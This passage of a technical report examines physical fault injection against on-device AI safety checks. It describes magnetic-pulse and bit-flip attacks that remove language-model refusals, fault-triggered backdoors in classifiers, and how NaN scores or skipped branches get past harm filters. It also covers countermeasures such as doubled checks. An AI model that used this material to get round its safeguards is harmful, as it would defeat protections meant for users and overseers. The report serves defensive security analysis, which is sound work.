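In response to the 2025 finding, MediaTek said that magnetic fault attacks are "out of scope for the MT6878 chipset", the technical name of the Dimensity 7300. It said it designs the chip for consumer products, not for finance or for hardware security modules, dedicated machines that guard cryptographic keys. It had not specifically hardened the chip against such attacks. MediaTek said products with higher security requirements, such as cryptocurrency wallets, should have their own countermeasures. It informed the affected phone makers.

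A sensible argument against fault protection is that it takes chip area, engineering time and testing, while most phone buyers will never face an attacker with a magnetic coil. Ledger argues that people routinely lose phones or have them stolen, so a phone's threat model can't reasonably exclude hardware attacks. Ledger sells devices built around more resistant chips, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its measurements don't depend on that interest. NCC Group wrote in 2020 that the severity of its own finding depends heavily on the product's threat model.

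MediaTek also seems to have changed its position. In 2020 it told NCC Group that it planned to add protections against faults to the boot ROM of an unnamed future chip. NCC Group had no chance to test them.

Espressif made a different choice for a much cheaper chip. It published a security advisory on the ESP32 V3 attack, requested an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and paid the researchers a $2,229 bounty. It could not repair existing chips because the fix requires new hardware. Espressif said the attack does not apply to several of its newer chips, but Delvaux and colleagues did not investigate why.

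An AI app's programmers can double its output check, but they cannot change the boot ROM beneath it. If the chip supplier puts physical faults out of scope, any claim that the doubled check resists a person holding the phone relies on hardware that the supplier does not promise will resist such faults. NCC Group advises device makers to ask suppliers about this while they are still choosing components.

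### How certifiers rate a physical attacker

Skilled attackers have had physical access to bank cards and passports for decades, and the industry that makes them has a method for deciding how much resistance is enough. Evaluators attack a product and estimate, in points, how much effort the easiest successful attack would take. The total determines what class of attacker the product can claim to resist.

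*Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (ENISA, 2025) is the EU cybersecurity agency's document on rating attacks for European certificates. The main factors are time, expertise, knowledge of the product, the number of devices needed and equipment. Evaluators can add points if an attack depends on special test samples from the manufacturer. PSA Certified (2025), a scheme for the chips in connected devices, likewise rates attacks by time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

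Evaluators using ENISA's method rate every factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for carrying it out on another device. They assume that whoever carries it out has complete instructions from whoever found it. Ledger's months of preparation would fall under the first rating, and its minutes of waiting under the second. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, points out that the general method of the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, combines the two phases.

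The following rating is an illustration loosely based on the Dimensity 7300 work. It assumes the attack takes less than a day to carry out, including opening the phone.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 3 (under a day) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Devices needed | 0 (fewer than 10) | 0 (fewer than 10) |
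| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

The illustrative attack scores 22 points in total. On ENISA's scale, 16 to 20 points means resistance to attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 "Moderate", and 31 or more "High", so this attack would limit the chip to Enhanced-Basic. If the evaluators counted the equipment as standard rather than specialised, that judgement alone would lower the total to 18 and the chip by one class, to Basic. No plausible scoring of this attack comes close to the 31 points needed for High. A real evaluation of a phone processor might use a different scale, since ENISA wrote this one for smartcards and similar devices.

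ENISA also considers how delay affects the value of a successful attack. An attack that takes a week to extract a lost card's own key is useless if the bank cancels the card within days, but an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile if the whole system shares the key. The weights of an on-device model resemble the shared key, because every phone with that model holds the same weights and a leak from one phone exposes them for all. A transient fault in an output check resembles the card's own key, because the attacker has to repeat the fault for each answer and on each phone.

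European law is starting to tie these ratings to types of product. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) distinguishes tamper-resistant chips and secure elements by the Common Criteria scale AVA_VAN, which runs from 1 to 5. A secure element is a small protected processor that typically holds payment or identity credentials. The regulation puts ordinary processors with security functions, such as secure boot, in a separate category.

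Draft standards from CENELEC, a European standards body, assign the levels to different types of hardware. For ordinary processors, *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) provides for level 1 or no claim of this kind. *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) covers levels 2 and 3, for attackers with "low but non-negligible" potential. Only *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) covers levels 4 and 5, for attackers with significant skills and resources.

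A phone can contain chips from more than one of these categories. Under the regulation, a secure element must be designed for at least level 4, and the European Commission allows manufacturers to build one into a larger chip. This protects the keys inside it, but a language model and its filters need far more memory and computing power than a secure element has, so they run on the main processor. Even if the secure element compared the score with the limit, the score would come from the main processor, where a fault could change it from 0.9 to 0.1 before the secure element received it.

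## Faults in small neural networks on embedded chips

To lower a harm score from 0.9 to 0.1, a fault has to change the result of a neural network's arithmetic. Researchers have tested such faults mostly on small image classifiers that recognize digits, animals or vehicles and run on microcontrollers or plug-in accelerators. None of these experiments involved a safety classifier, but a safety classifier computes its score in much the same way, and several of the results are directly relevant to whether running it twice would help.

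### Weights, arithmetic and the decision

A classifier first reads its weights from memory. Each layer then multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function, a simple formula such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer gives one raw score for each class, and a final step turns these scores into a decision.

Suppose a safety classifier gives a text a raw score of 3.2 for "harmful" and 1.0 for "harmless". A function called softmax converts these into probabilities:

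```
P(harmful) = e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^1.0) = 24.5 / (24.5 + 2.7) = 0.9
```

The program then compares 0.9 with the limit of 0.5 and blocks the text. A fault can strike at any point in this process.

An error in the weights can be persistent or transient. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) aimed a laser at the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller, the kind of memory where small devices keep their weights. They caused transient errors by changing single bits as the chip read them, which left the stored data intact. They also used two laser spots to cause two faults in the same read, so an attacker can inject multiple faults, at least in a laboratory with the chip's package open.

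Each sum in a layer can have thousands of terms, so an arithmetic error in one term often makes little difference, and later layers can absorb it. No later layer can absorb an error in the final step. That step is also short and ends in a comparison, so it is the part of the network that most resembles a coded check.

A neural network on an embedded processor runs as ordinary code. *CRAFT* (Malik, Mihir and Aysu, 2025) simulated 9,248 clock glitches on a RISC-V processor, using eight kinds of instruction from a neural network program, including those that load weights and those that control the loop in the final layer. Of these glitches, 248 (2.7%) made the processor skip an instruction, store a wrong result or jump to a wrong address. Some of these faults raised no error signal.

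*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on physical chips, by Fukuda and colleagues (2022) and Lee and colleagues (2025). In both, clock glitches ended the network's final step, the softmax loop, too early, and the network then put every input into the first class on its list. In a safety classifier, such a fault would let everything through if the first class were "harmless" and block everything if it were "harmful". Putting "harmful" first is safer and takes no extra work, but it helps only against this type of fault.

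### From dozens of faults to one

The first physical experiments suggested that a network's arithmetic is hard to subvert. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) fired a laser at an opened 8-bit microcontroller running a network of 41 neurons with random weights, causing one fault at a time in the activation functions. Faults in three of the four functions produced predictable errors, such as a zero in place of the correct value. Faults in the fourth, softmax, produced either no output or invalid values.

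The researchers then simulated the same errors in networks that recognised handwritten digits. To have a better-than-even chance of changing an answer, an attacker had to fault at least half of the neurons in a layer with two of the functions, and at least three quarters with the third. In a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 to 60 faults in a single run. By contrast, they point out that an attacker can get past a smartcard's PIN check by skipping a single comparison.

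Later work reduced the number of faults needed to one. Gaine and colleagues (2023) used magnetic pulses and lasers to test a small image classifier with 8-bit weights on a 32-bit microcontroller. According to Hommes and colleagues, a single magnetic pulse could end a layer's calculation early or corrupt values within it, and the network then misclassified the picture. A program computes a layer in a loop, so one skipped instruction can make the processor leave the loop before it has computed many of the layer's values.

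Published summaries differ on how much control Gaine and colleagues had. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, describe the wrong answers as targeted, while Hommes and colleagues classify them as untargeted. Breier and colleagues also mention a "memory effect", in which a fault's effects persisted in the computation.

### Lasting damage in a commercial accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB device that runs neural networks for a small computer. Its internal design is not public, so it is closer to a real target than a microcontroller running the researchers' own code. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues fired bursts of magnetic pulses at the device as it ran a small digit classifier. They used 10 million injections to search for settings that worked. Most of the resulting faults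 were crashes and similar failures. They then repeated successful settings 100 times. The classifier gave a wrong digit in 21% of these runs, the system failed in 32%, and the fault did not succeed in 47%.

The researchers did not choose which wrong digit appeared. In one example, the correct digit had a probability of 0.98 before the fault and a different digit had a probability of 1 after it, so a high probability does not show that the hardware worked. In another, the probabilities were spread out, and a wrong digit led the correct one by 0.34 to 0.24. Hommes and colleagues mention a test for softmax faults that takes little computation, which is to check that the probabilities add up to about 1. Both faulty outputs would have passed, because the errors arose before softmax, which then worked correctly on the wrong numbers.

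*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* covers larger networks on the same device. Its three networks sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection, and were 71% to 78% accurate before any fault. The three researchers, who also wrote *The Weight of a Bit*, delivered one magnetic pulse per trial and then measured accuracy on 512 pictures. The device was classifying during the pulse in half of the trials, and was idle with the model loaded in the rest. The table totals the results for the three networks.

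| Outcome | Pulse while classifying | Pulse while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unchanged | 332 of 768 | 404 of 768 |
| Small change in accuracy | 49 | 60 |
| Collapse until the model was reloaded | 188 | 190 |
| Device stopped working until restarted | 199 | 114 |

In about a quarter of trials, one pulse cut accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The device reported no error. These rates come from a spot on the chip that the researchers chose because it produced faults, so a pulse at a random spot would have less effect. The idle trials show that authenticating the weights at loading is not enough, because a fault can damage them afterwards.

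This result is a serious problem for a doubled check, because a device that runs a safety classifier twice on the same damaged weights gets the same wrong answer twice, and comparing the answers doesn't reveal the fault. The damage is a common-cause fault that can occur before either run begins. Reloading the weights between runs would help, but could be slow for a large model. The researchers suggest regularly classifying a reference picture whose correct answer is known. A guardrail could likewise score a sample text that it should always block.

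Such damage might not help the attacker. After some collapses, the classifier still gave varied answers and agreed with its undamaged version on about 23% of pictures, while after others it put every picture in the same class. A safety classifier damaged in the second way would pass every text or block every text, and nothing in the experiment suggests that an attacker could choose which.

### Why 8-bit integers hold up better

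How a device stores its weights affects how much harm an error does. Training usually uses floating-point numbers, whose exponent sets the scale, like the power of ten in scientific notation. One wrong bit in the exponent of a 32-bit number can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers instead, from −128 to 127. If 0.5 is stored as 64, the largest error one wrong bit can cause is changing it to −64, which represents −0.5.

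Breier, Kučerák and Hou compared 32-bit and 16-bit floating point with 8-bit and 4-bit integers in four image classifiers. They loaded the weights into a memory chip 4 megabytes at a time and hit the chip with one magnetic pulse. They then ran the damaged model on an undisturbed graphics card. Each pulse corrupted about 6% to 7.5% of the bits, whatever the format, so the differences in accuracy came mostly from how each format responded to errors.

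Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing in the 32-bit models and nearly all of the 16-bit ones. The 8-bit models did far better overall. With 8-bit weights, VGG-11, the largest network, kept its normal accuracy of 68% when some parts were damaged, but damage to other parts lowered it to 54% in one case and 0.15% in another. The three smaller networks lost much of their accuracy wherever the damage occurred, and at worst they also fell to the level of guessing.

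Part of VGG-11's advantage was its size. A single layer holds most of its weights, and the researchers estimate that one pulse changed only about 0.6% of that layer. The 4-bit models were generally more fragile than the 8-bit ones. They pack two weights into each byte, so one corrupted byte damages both weights. Language models on phones often use 4-bit weights, so the favourable result for 8-bit integers doesn't directly apply to them.

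Floating-point damage can also defeat a coded check by producing NaN ("not a number"), a value that marks an invalid result. About 1.3% of the damaged 32-bit weights became NaN, and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. If the harm score becomes NaN, the test "score > limit" is false, because ordering comparisons with NaN are always false. The three-line check would then show the answer, and a second comparison would give the same result. A programmer can avoid this by reversing the test, so that the device shows an answer only if the score is at or below the limit.

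A network that tolerates random damage may still be vulnerable to damage chosen by an attacker. Dumont and colleagues cite a simulation in which the attacker picked the most harmful bits, and 13 wrong bits out of 93 million cut the accuracy of an 8-bit network from 69.8% to 0.1%. None of the physical experiments described here had that much control over a network that large.

### A fault as the trigger for planted behaviour

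A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a secret trigger is present. The trigger is usually a mark in the input, such as a few altered pixels. Earlier work used faults to plant backdoors. *FooBaR* (2021), for example, did this by skipping instructions during training. Hommes and colleagues, most of them at Radboud University, instead used the fault as the trigger.

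The attacker tampers with a model before the maker installs it, so that one particular wrong value inside the network makes it output a class the attacker chose. That value does not occur in normal use. Later, someone with physical access to the device causes the fault that produces it. The researchers tested this attack on microcontrollers running classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour pictures.

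Magnetic pulses produced the intended wrong value in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the model and the operation disturbed. Voltage glitches produced it in 32.2% of attempts in one experiment and in nearly all attempts in three others. Whenever that value appeared, the network chose the planted class. The tampered digit models still classified 97.4% to 99.4% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The same fault had no visible effect on a model without the backdoor.

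Testing the model beforehand gave limited protection. The researchers tried four established backdoor detectors. When the trigger was a change to the input picture, all four found it in the digit model and three found it in the colour-picture model. When the trigger was a change inside the network, between zero and three found it. Most detectors look for suspicious inputs, but in this attack the input is clean. When the researchers adapted one detector by injecting the fault during its tests, it caught the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all harmless inputs.

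This attack requires someone who can alter the model and someone with physical access to the device, so a phone owner acting alone is unlikely to carry it out. It is more plausible against a robot or camera whose maker downloads a model from a public collection. Secure boot would not prevent the attack if the maker signed the tampered model.

Hommes and colleagues also tested temporal redundancy. They ran the input-copying step twice, each time adding and then removing a different random number, and compared the results. The comparison detected faults in 21.4% of 500 magnetic pulses, and no pulse triggered the backdoor. This is good evidence that the comparison holds against single faults. Two well-placed faults could in principle defeat it, but the team's equipment could not deliver two strong pulses close enough together to test this. When they designed the same protection for the network's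 multiplications, one instruction became ten, and a simulation found eight pairs of instruction skips that would get past it.

Their survey of 17 earlier studies of physical attacks on embedded networks shows how unusual this degree of control is. Fifteen of the studies aimed to cause wrong classifications, and two aimed to copy the model. The survey marks none of the attacks as targeted, meaning able to force an input into a class of the attacker's choice. It puts an asterisk on two, one in which the attacker could steer results to several classes and one in which the attacker could pick a class and make the network miss it.

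Faults that don't target a particular wrong answer are more useful against a guardrail than against an image classifier. An image classifier with 1,000 classes can be wrong in 999 ways, and an attacker may want only one of them. A safety classifier often has just two classes, so the only wrong answer about a harmful text is "harmless", which is what the attacker wants.

### Faults in systems that learn and act

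Some devices keep learning while in use. In Q-learning, a program estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The simplest form keeps these estimates in a table. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) used voltage and clock glitches to test five versions of the method on a microcontroller.

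In a simple grid game with four possible moves, faults could change the program's chosen move without altering the table. Of the 37 voltage-glitch settings the researchers examined in detail, nine made the program choose "up" in at least 92% of the runs that did not crash. A version designed to cope with uncertainty in its surroundings was vulnerable in the same way. By the same reasoning, training a safety classifier to resist cleverly worded prompts gives no assurance that it will resist faults.

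The most damaging result came from a traffic light controller in a simulated junction. One glitch put an infinite value into the controller's table, and the researchers injected no more faults after that. Accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, or 148 times the normal figure, and did not recover during the rest of the test. Less than 4% of the table was wrong. The controller kept running throughout, so a monitor that only detects crashes would have missed the problem.

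The same controller was much harder to attack at its decision step. It chooses between two signal phases, so this step is a single comparison, like the second line of the harm check. Across two traffic situations, 9,040 voltage glitches never flipped the choice, and the device crashed in at least 99% of attempts. The researchers suggest that a glitch strong enough to disturb the comparison may also crash the program. If a crash leaves the answer blocked, this result is encouraging for coded checks.

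The result is also narrow, since it covers one program on one chip, and the researchers did not try clock glitches on this controller. In a wider search, some settings flipped the choice once but failed on every retest. The researchers reasonably did not count these as successes because they wanted a repeatable attack, but a device owner who wants one forbidden answer needs only one flip.

Slooff and colleagues also tried keeping three copies of the table and taking a majority vote. Of 200 glitched updates, 72 caused an error in the table, and the vote corrected all 72. The other 128 halted the device. But the program reads some inputs, such as the reward in the grid game, only once and uses them to update all three copies. If a glitch changed one of these inputs to another ordinary number, the error would reach every copy and the vote would accept it. The voting code also runs only once,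 and the researchers did not attack it on the traffic controller. They did not test an attacker who corrupts several copies in the same update.

### What changes on a real device

All of these researchers had help that a phone or a finished robot would not give them.

| Study | What they tested | What helped them |
|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues, lasers | 41 neurons on an opened 8-bit chip | Their own code, which signalled when the targeted function ran |
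| Bhasin and colleagues | A digit classifier on the Compute Stick | Their own model and a signal at the start of each run |
| Breier and colleagues, number formats | Weights in a separate memory chip | Full access to the memory's contents before and after each pulse |
| Hommes and colleagues | Two kinds of picture classifier on microcontrollers | Their own code with timing signals, and control of the model beforehand |
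| Slooff and colleagues | A grid game and a simulated junction | Their own code with timing signals |

The timing signals matter most for faults in the decision step, which lasts a tiny fraction of a run. Slooff and colleagues acknowledge that an unmodified device would not provide these signals, so an attacker would have to infer the timing from another source and practise on an identical device. Hommes and colleagues argue that this makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness. Both points are right, but neither group measured how much harder the attack becomes.

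Lasting damage to weights depends less on precise timing or knowledge of the chip. In the 2026 Compute Stick experiments, the researchers had only rough control over timing, did not know the chip's internal layout, and caused as many collapses in an idle device as in a busy one. The result is therefore more likely to carry over to a product with unknown code, although the attacker would have little control over what the damaged classifier does.

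VGG-11 has about 130 million weights, while the language models on phones have up to several billion, so a pulse that corrupts a few megabytes would affect a much smaller share of a language model. Breier, Kučerák and Hou chose a memory chip without error correction to see the effect of each format clearly. They note that highly integrated chips often correct errors and spread neighbouring data across the memory. On a phone, those features could repair some of the damage or scatter it through the model.

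## Faults and learned refusal in language models

A learned refusal is the most likely reply to a harmful request, and the model computes it with the same weights and arithmetic as any other reply. No single instruction carries it out, so an attacker cannot skip it as they might skip a branch. According to *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026), earlier research traced refusal to a small part of a model's internal signals and to a sparse set of its weights. If corrupted data disturbs that part but leaves most of the rest intact, a refusal may stop being the most likely reply, while the model keeps its grammar and most of its knowledge. Most corrupted data, however, changes nothing, turns the answer into gibberish or crashes the program.

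### Magnetic pulses on two NVIDIA boards

Horvath and colleagues tested this on real hardware, in what they call the first physical fault-injection attack able to eliminate refusal in modern language models. They used two boards, the Jetson Orin Nano, with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the more powerful Jetson AGX Thor, with 128. Each board ran Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, open-weight models from Meta and Google with about a billion parameters each. The team sent the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and disturbed the board with magnetic pulses while the model generated its answer. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random. The team turned this off so that random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

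Two other language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, graded the answers. They marked an answer as unsafe only if it contained specific harmful content that someone could act on. A vague, evasive or garbled reply could still count as a bypassed refusal. The table gives DeepSeek's grades, and GLM's differ by at most six percentage points.

| Model and board | Refusal bypassed within 15 attempts | Unsafe answer within 15 attempts | Refusal bypassed within 50 attempts | Unsafe answer within 50 attempts |
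|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Orin Nano | 81% | 40% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma, Orin Nano | 65% | 39% | 78% | 53% |
| Gemma, Thor | 37% | 28% | 53% | 40% |
| Llama, Thor | 29% | 15% | 58% | 34% |

Within 50 attempts per request, the models gave unsafe answers to between 34% and 97% of the requests. Getting past the refusal was easier than getting a harmful answer. After 15 attempts, Llama on the Orin Nano had failed to refuse 81 requests at least once but had given unsafe answers to only 40.

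These figures count a request as answered if any attempt worked. This measure suits an owner who needs only one answer, but it doesn't show how rarely a single pulse succeeds. If every request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 34% within 50 attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 0.8% per attempt, and 97% to about 6.8%. Researchers broke the start-up protections of the ESP32 V3 and the Dimensity 7300 at rates of 0.1% to 2%. On this evidence, learned refusal is no harder to defeat than a coded check, at least on a board the attackers could study freely.

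The attempts can also be quick. The Orin Nano produces a token in about 20 milliseconds, so a 256-token answer takes about five seconds and 50 attempts take a little over four minutes. Five seconds per attempt is far less than the 30 seconds assumed earlier for a device that has to restart each time, but it excludes restarts and the work of finding a fault that succeeds.

The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with the 40% for the same model and board after 15 attempts. If the other attempts had been made under the same conditions, the share could have risen to about 82% at most, however much the requests varied in difficulty. Conditions were probably better in some attempts than in others, and an attacker without the team's experience of the board might do worse. In the other three cases, the share rose more slowly than it would have if all the requests were equally hard, which suggests that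 this kind of fault works much less often on some requests than on others.

Results on the Thor were lower partly because the pulses were less precise. The board also tended to overheat without its normal cooling and then slow down, so its speed varied a lot. Horvath and colleagues expect that better timing would bring the Thor close to the theoretical maximum, but they have not shown this.

Both boards encrypt their working memory by default, but this did not stop the attack. The encryption hides the data from someone who taps the memory's wiring, but the board does not check whether the data has changed. When a pulse corrupts an encrypted block, the board decrypts it into at least 16 random bytes and keeps computing with them. A maker cannot assume that a chip with "encrypted memory" on its data sheet is protected against faults.

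### Refusals that stay broken

The pulses in those tests mostly caused transient faults. In a separate experiment on the Thor only, the team aimed for persistent faults by disturbing the board as it loaded the model's weights into memory. The software that runs the models does not check the weights after loading, so the damage stays until someone reloads the model.

One such fault changed the answers to many requests at once. In the best case for an attacker, Llama's refusals fell from 98 of the 100 requests to between 23 and 35, depending on how the board had started up, and its unsafe answers rose from two to between 32 and 38. Gemma's refusals fell from 93 to 47, and its unsafe answers rose from five to 50. GLM counted slightly more refusals from the damaged models, with 34 to 45 for Llama and 52 for Gemma.

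Both models stayed about as capable as before. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's score fell from 47% to 46% and Gemma's stayed at 39%. Someone asking a damaged model ordinary questions would probably not notice a difference. Other persistent faults were less useful to an attacker. One left Gemma with 82 refusals, and another lowered its MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

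Even the most effective persistent faults left a quarter to a half of the refusals in place, so "eliminating refusal" overstates their effect. But a device that asked the damaged model the same question twice would use the same damaged weights both times.

The team also simulated this damage in software and compared the answers. For 11 of 12 persistent faults in Gemma, at least 98 of the 100 answers matched the simulation's exactly. This is a good reason to take simulated results seriously when the simulation reproduces what a pulse does to the chip. Much of the other research on refusal has not tested whether simulated changes match a pulse's effects.

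In another experiment, an Orin Nano controlled a robot arm. Some pulses made the arm lunge, and in one filmed case it lunged towards a hand reaching into its workspace.

### How far the results carry over

On the developer kits, the researchers could save time in the persistent-fault experiment by reloading the weights in software without restarting the board. On a locked device, an attacker would have to restart after each failure, which the researchers say can take minutes with larger models. After a cold start, the attacker also has to repeat some of the preparation, because the system may place the model elsewhere in memory.

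Models of one billion parameters are at the small end of what phones run. A larger model may spread refusal over more weights, but the team tested no larger models. They also tested no models with secret weights.

No separate filter checked the answers in these experiments. On a phone with an output filter, an unsafe answer would still have to pass the three-line harm check, and a fault that weakens refusal does not by itself change the filter's score. This gives phone makers a reason to keep a separate filter even if the model refuses reliably. The experiments give no estimate of how often an attacker could defeat both the refusal and the filter.

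Horvath and colleagues describe a "narrow margin" between removing refusal and crashing the system or getting incoherent text, but they give no crash rate for the language-model tests. Without one, it is hard to say how long 50 attempts would take on a device that restarts slowly, or how noticeable the attack would be to another user.

The grades are also uncertain. The two AI judges agreed on 70% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the damage, and agreed least when the model was badly damaged. In an extra series of tests with Llama on the Thor, at least one judge found an unsafe answer to 43 requests, but both agreed on only 29. The unsafe counts are therefore estimates that could be off by several points, or more where the damage was heavy.

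The team notified NVIDIA on 9 October 2026, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report on 19 October. The paper, published in November, mentions no further response, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA considers such faults a flaw to fix or, like MediaTek, something its chips are not meant to withstand.

### Flipped bits in memory

Other researchers flip single bits in a model's stored weights and count how many flips it takes before the model stops refusing. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, simulated this on ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. After 5 to 25 flips, the models gave harmful answers to 80% to 98% of 159 test requests, compared with 1% to 18% before, and lost an average of 2.3 percentage points on ordinary tasks. Larger models were not consistently safer. With error correction off, the researchers then caused real flips on a workstation graphics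 card using Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses memory so intensively that neighbouring cells lose their charge. Five models then gave harmful answers to 69% to 91% of the requests. The attacker was a program sharing the card with the model and needed no physical access, so this result does not conflict with the claim that the Jetson attack was the first physical one. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, tested whether smaller number formats protect against such attacks by simulating flips in three models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three.

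| Weight format | Harmful answers before | After 25 simulated flips | After 150 simulated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 4% to 13% | 79% to 92% | 85% to 93% |
| 8-bit floating point | 4% to 15% | 3% to 17% | 1% to 67% |
| 8-bit integer | 5% to 18% | 26% to 52% | 74% to 86% |
| 4-bit integer | 6% to 16% | 42% to 84% | 81% to 85% |

The 8-bit formats were much harder to affect than the 16-bit one, but 8-bit integers only delayed the outcome. With 4 bits, which phones often use, two of the three models did about as badly as with 16 bits. Converting two damaged 16-bit models to 8 bits did not repair them, and they gave almost as many harmful answers as before, or slightly more.

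The physical results on the Jetson boards do not show the same advantage. Llama gave the most unsafe answers on the Orin Nano, where its weights were in an 8-bit format, and the fewest on the Thor, where they were in a 16-bit format. The boards differ in too many other ways for this to show that the 8-bit format is worse. But a pulse that scrambles 16 bytes or more is a different fault from a single flipped bit, so a maker can't rely on the simulated advantage.

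Horvath and colleagues also simulated such 16-byte faults, and the results help to explain the difference. With 16-bit weights, about 3% of randomly placed faults in Llama and 13% to 14% in Gemma added ten or more unsafe answers. With plain 8-bit integers, none of the 200 faults sampled per model did so. In the 8-bit format used on the Orin Nano, which is built differently, the shares were 2% and about 7%. A smaller format can therefore make harmful random faults rarer, but the most damaging single faults still raised the number of unsafe answers in all nine formats tested, to as many as 76 out of 100 in one case.

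The grading problem is worse in this research than in the Jetson experiments. Zahran and colleagues compared three AI judges on a model with 8-bit floating-point weights and no flipped bits. Two judges marked 3% to 4% of its answers as harmful, and the third marked 60%. Coalson and colleagues found that their judge often marked meaningless repetition as harmful if the model did not openly refuse. They concluded that the judge had therefore overstated the success of an older method they used for comparison.

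### Errors that nobody intended

Research on accidental hardware errors gives some idea of how random faults affect a language model. The studies below all used software to inject errors, and none tested refusal.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits while six small language models ran on a server graphics card. With one flipped bit, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced a different output, and with eight, 85.6% did. If each of eight faults independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or a different output, the rate would be 86%, so the random faults seem to have interacted little.

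Most of the increase came from crashes. Silent errors, in which the model finishes normally with a changed output, grew much more slowly and sometimes levelled off. Chai and colleagues suggest that many runs crashed before they could produce a wrong answer. This is mildly encouraging for defences that force an attacker to cause several faults in one run, because each extra fault could crash the program, although carefully placed faults may crash it less often.

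Damage to stored weights can look harmless on average but occasionally be severe. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 simulated trials on a 125-million-parameter language model with 8-bit weights, with random bit flips at a rate of 3 in 10,000. In 26 trials the model's ability to predict text collapsed, while in most of the others it stayed close to normal. In some of the collapses, one of the flipped bits alone was enough to reproduce the failure. A maker who tests a model with a few dozen random faults could easily miss such failures.

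In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied accidental errors in three open-weight models on 13 tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and programming. An error in one token can spoil the rest of an answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. One remedy they propose is to generate the first token of the answer twice and compare the two copies before going on, a form of temporal redundancy inside the model. This adds little computation, since the device repeats only one token. The comparison could catch a transient fault that changes one copy, but not an error in the stored weights.

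## How a doubled check works and what it promises

Generating one token twice and comparing the copies is an example of temporal redundancy, a technique engineers developed for accidental errors long before language models existed. According to *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026), researchers have studied one version, which repeats single instructions, for two decades, and Stanford's ARGOS satellite used it. In orbit, a stray particle may flip a bit in one copy of a calculation, but a second particle is very unlikely to cause the same error in the other copy. An attacker, however, can try to cause the same error in both. *Soft-Error Characterization and Hardening Trade-offs in Static PCHB Asynchronous Circuits* (2026), which deals with duplicated circuits, states that duplication depends on the chance of related faults in both copies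 at once being negligible.

### Two rounds on one harmful answer

In simplified form, a doubled harm check looks like this:

```
round 1: if not (harm_score(answer) <= limit): block
round 2: if not (harm_score(answer) <= limit): restart
show answer
```

Both "block" and "restart" end the process, so the device reaches the last line only if both rounds classify the answer as harmless. A score passes only if it is at or below the limit, so an invalid score (NaN) also fails.

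The harmful answer scores 0.9 against a limit of 0.5, so on a working chip, round 1 blocks it and round 2 never runs. If a fault makes the processor skip the branch in round 1, it continues to round 2, computes the score again, gets 0.9 and restarts. The two rounds have reached different results for the same text, which should not happen without a fault. Restarting is better than blocking because it clears transient errors and makes the device reload the model's weights.

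Harmless answers have to pass both rounds, so the extra cost falls on ordinary use.

A programmer could also let both rounds finish and then compare their results. But that comparison would end in a single branch, and a fault that skipped that branch would make both rounds useless. The version above avoids this because each round can stop the answer on its own.

Boone and Khan (2021), in *Software-Based Fault Injection Countermeasures (Part 2/3)*, advise programmers at NCC Group's clients on such code, and several of their points apply to a guardrail. If a program shows an answer when *either* round classifies it as harmless, the attacker has two chances, and a 1% chance of success becomes about 2%. If the program keeps its verdict in a variable, it should reset the variable to "blocked" before round 2. Otherwise, a fault that skips round 2 leaves the verdict from round 1 in place, and the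 program counts it twice.

The compiler can also remove the second copy of a check, because compilers remove calculations that look redundant. Boone and Khan mark the relevant values as "volatile", which instructs the compiler to read them from memory each time, and advise programmers to inspect the compiled program. They found no reliable way to load a constant twice in C, so if a limit of 0.5 is written into the program, the processor may load it once and use it in both checks.

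### Two copies or three

Two copies can reveal a fault but not which copy is wrong. With three copies, the device can take a majority vote and continue. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* puts the running time at double for two copies and triple for three.

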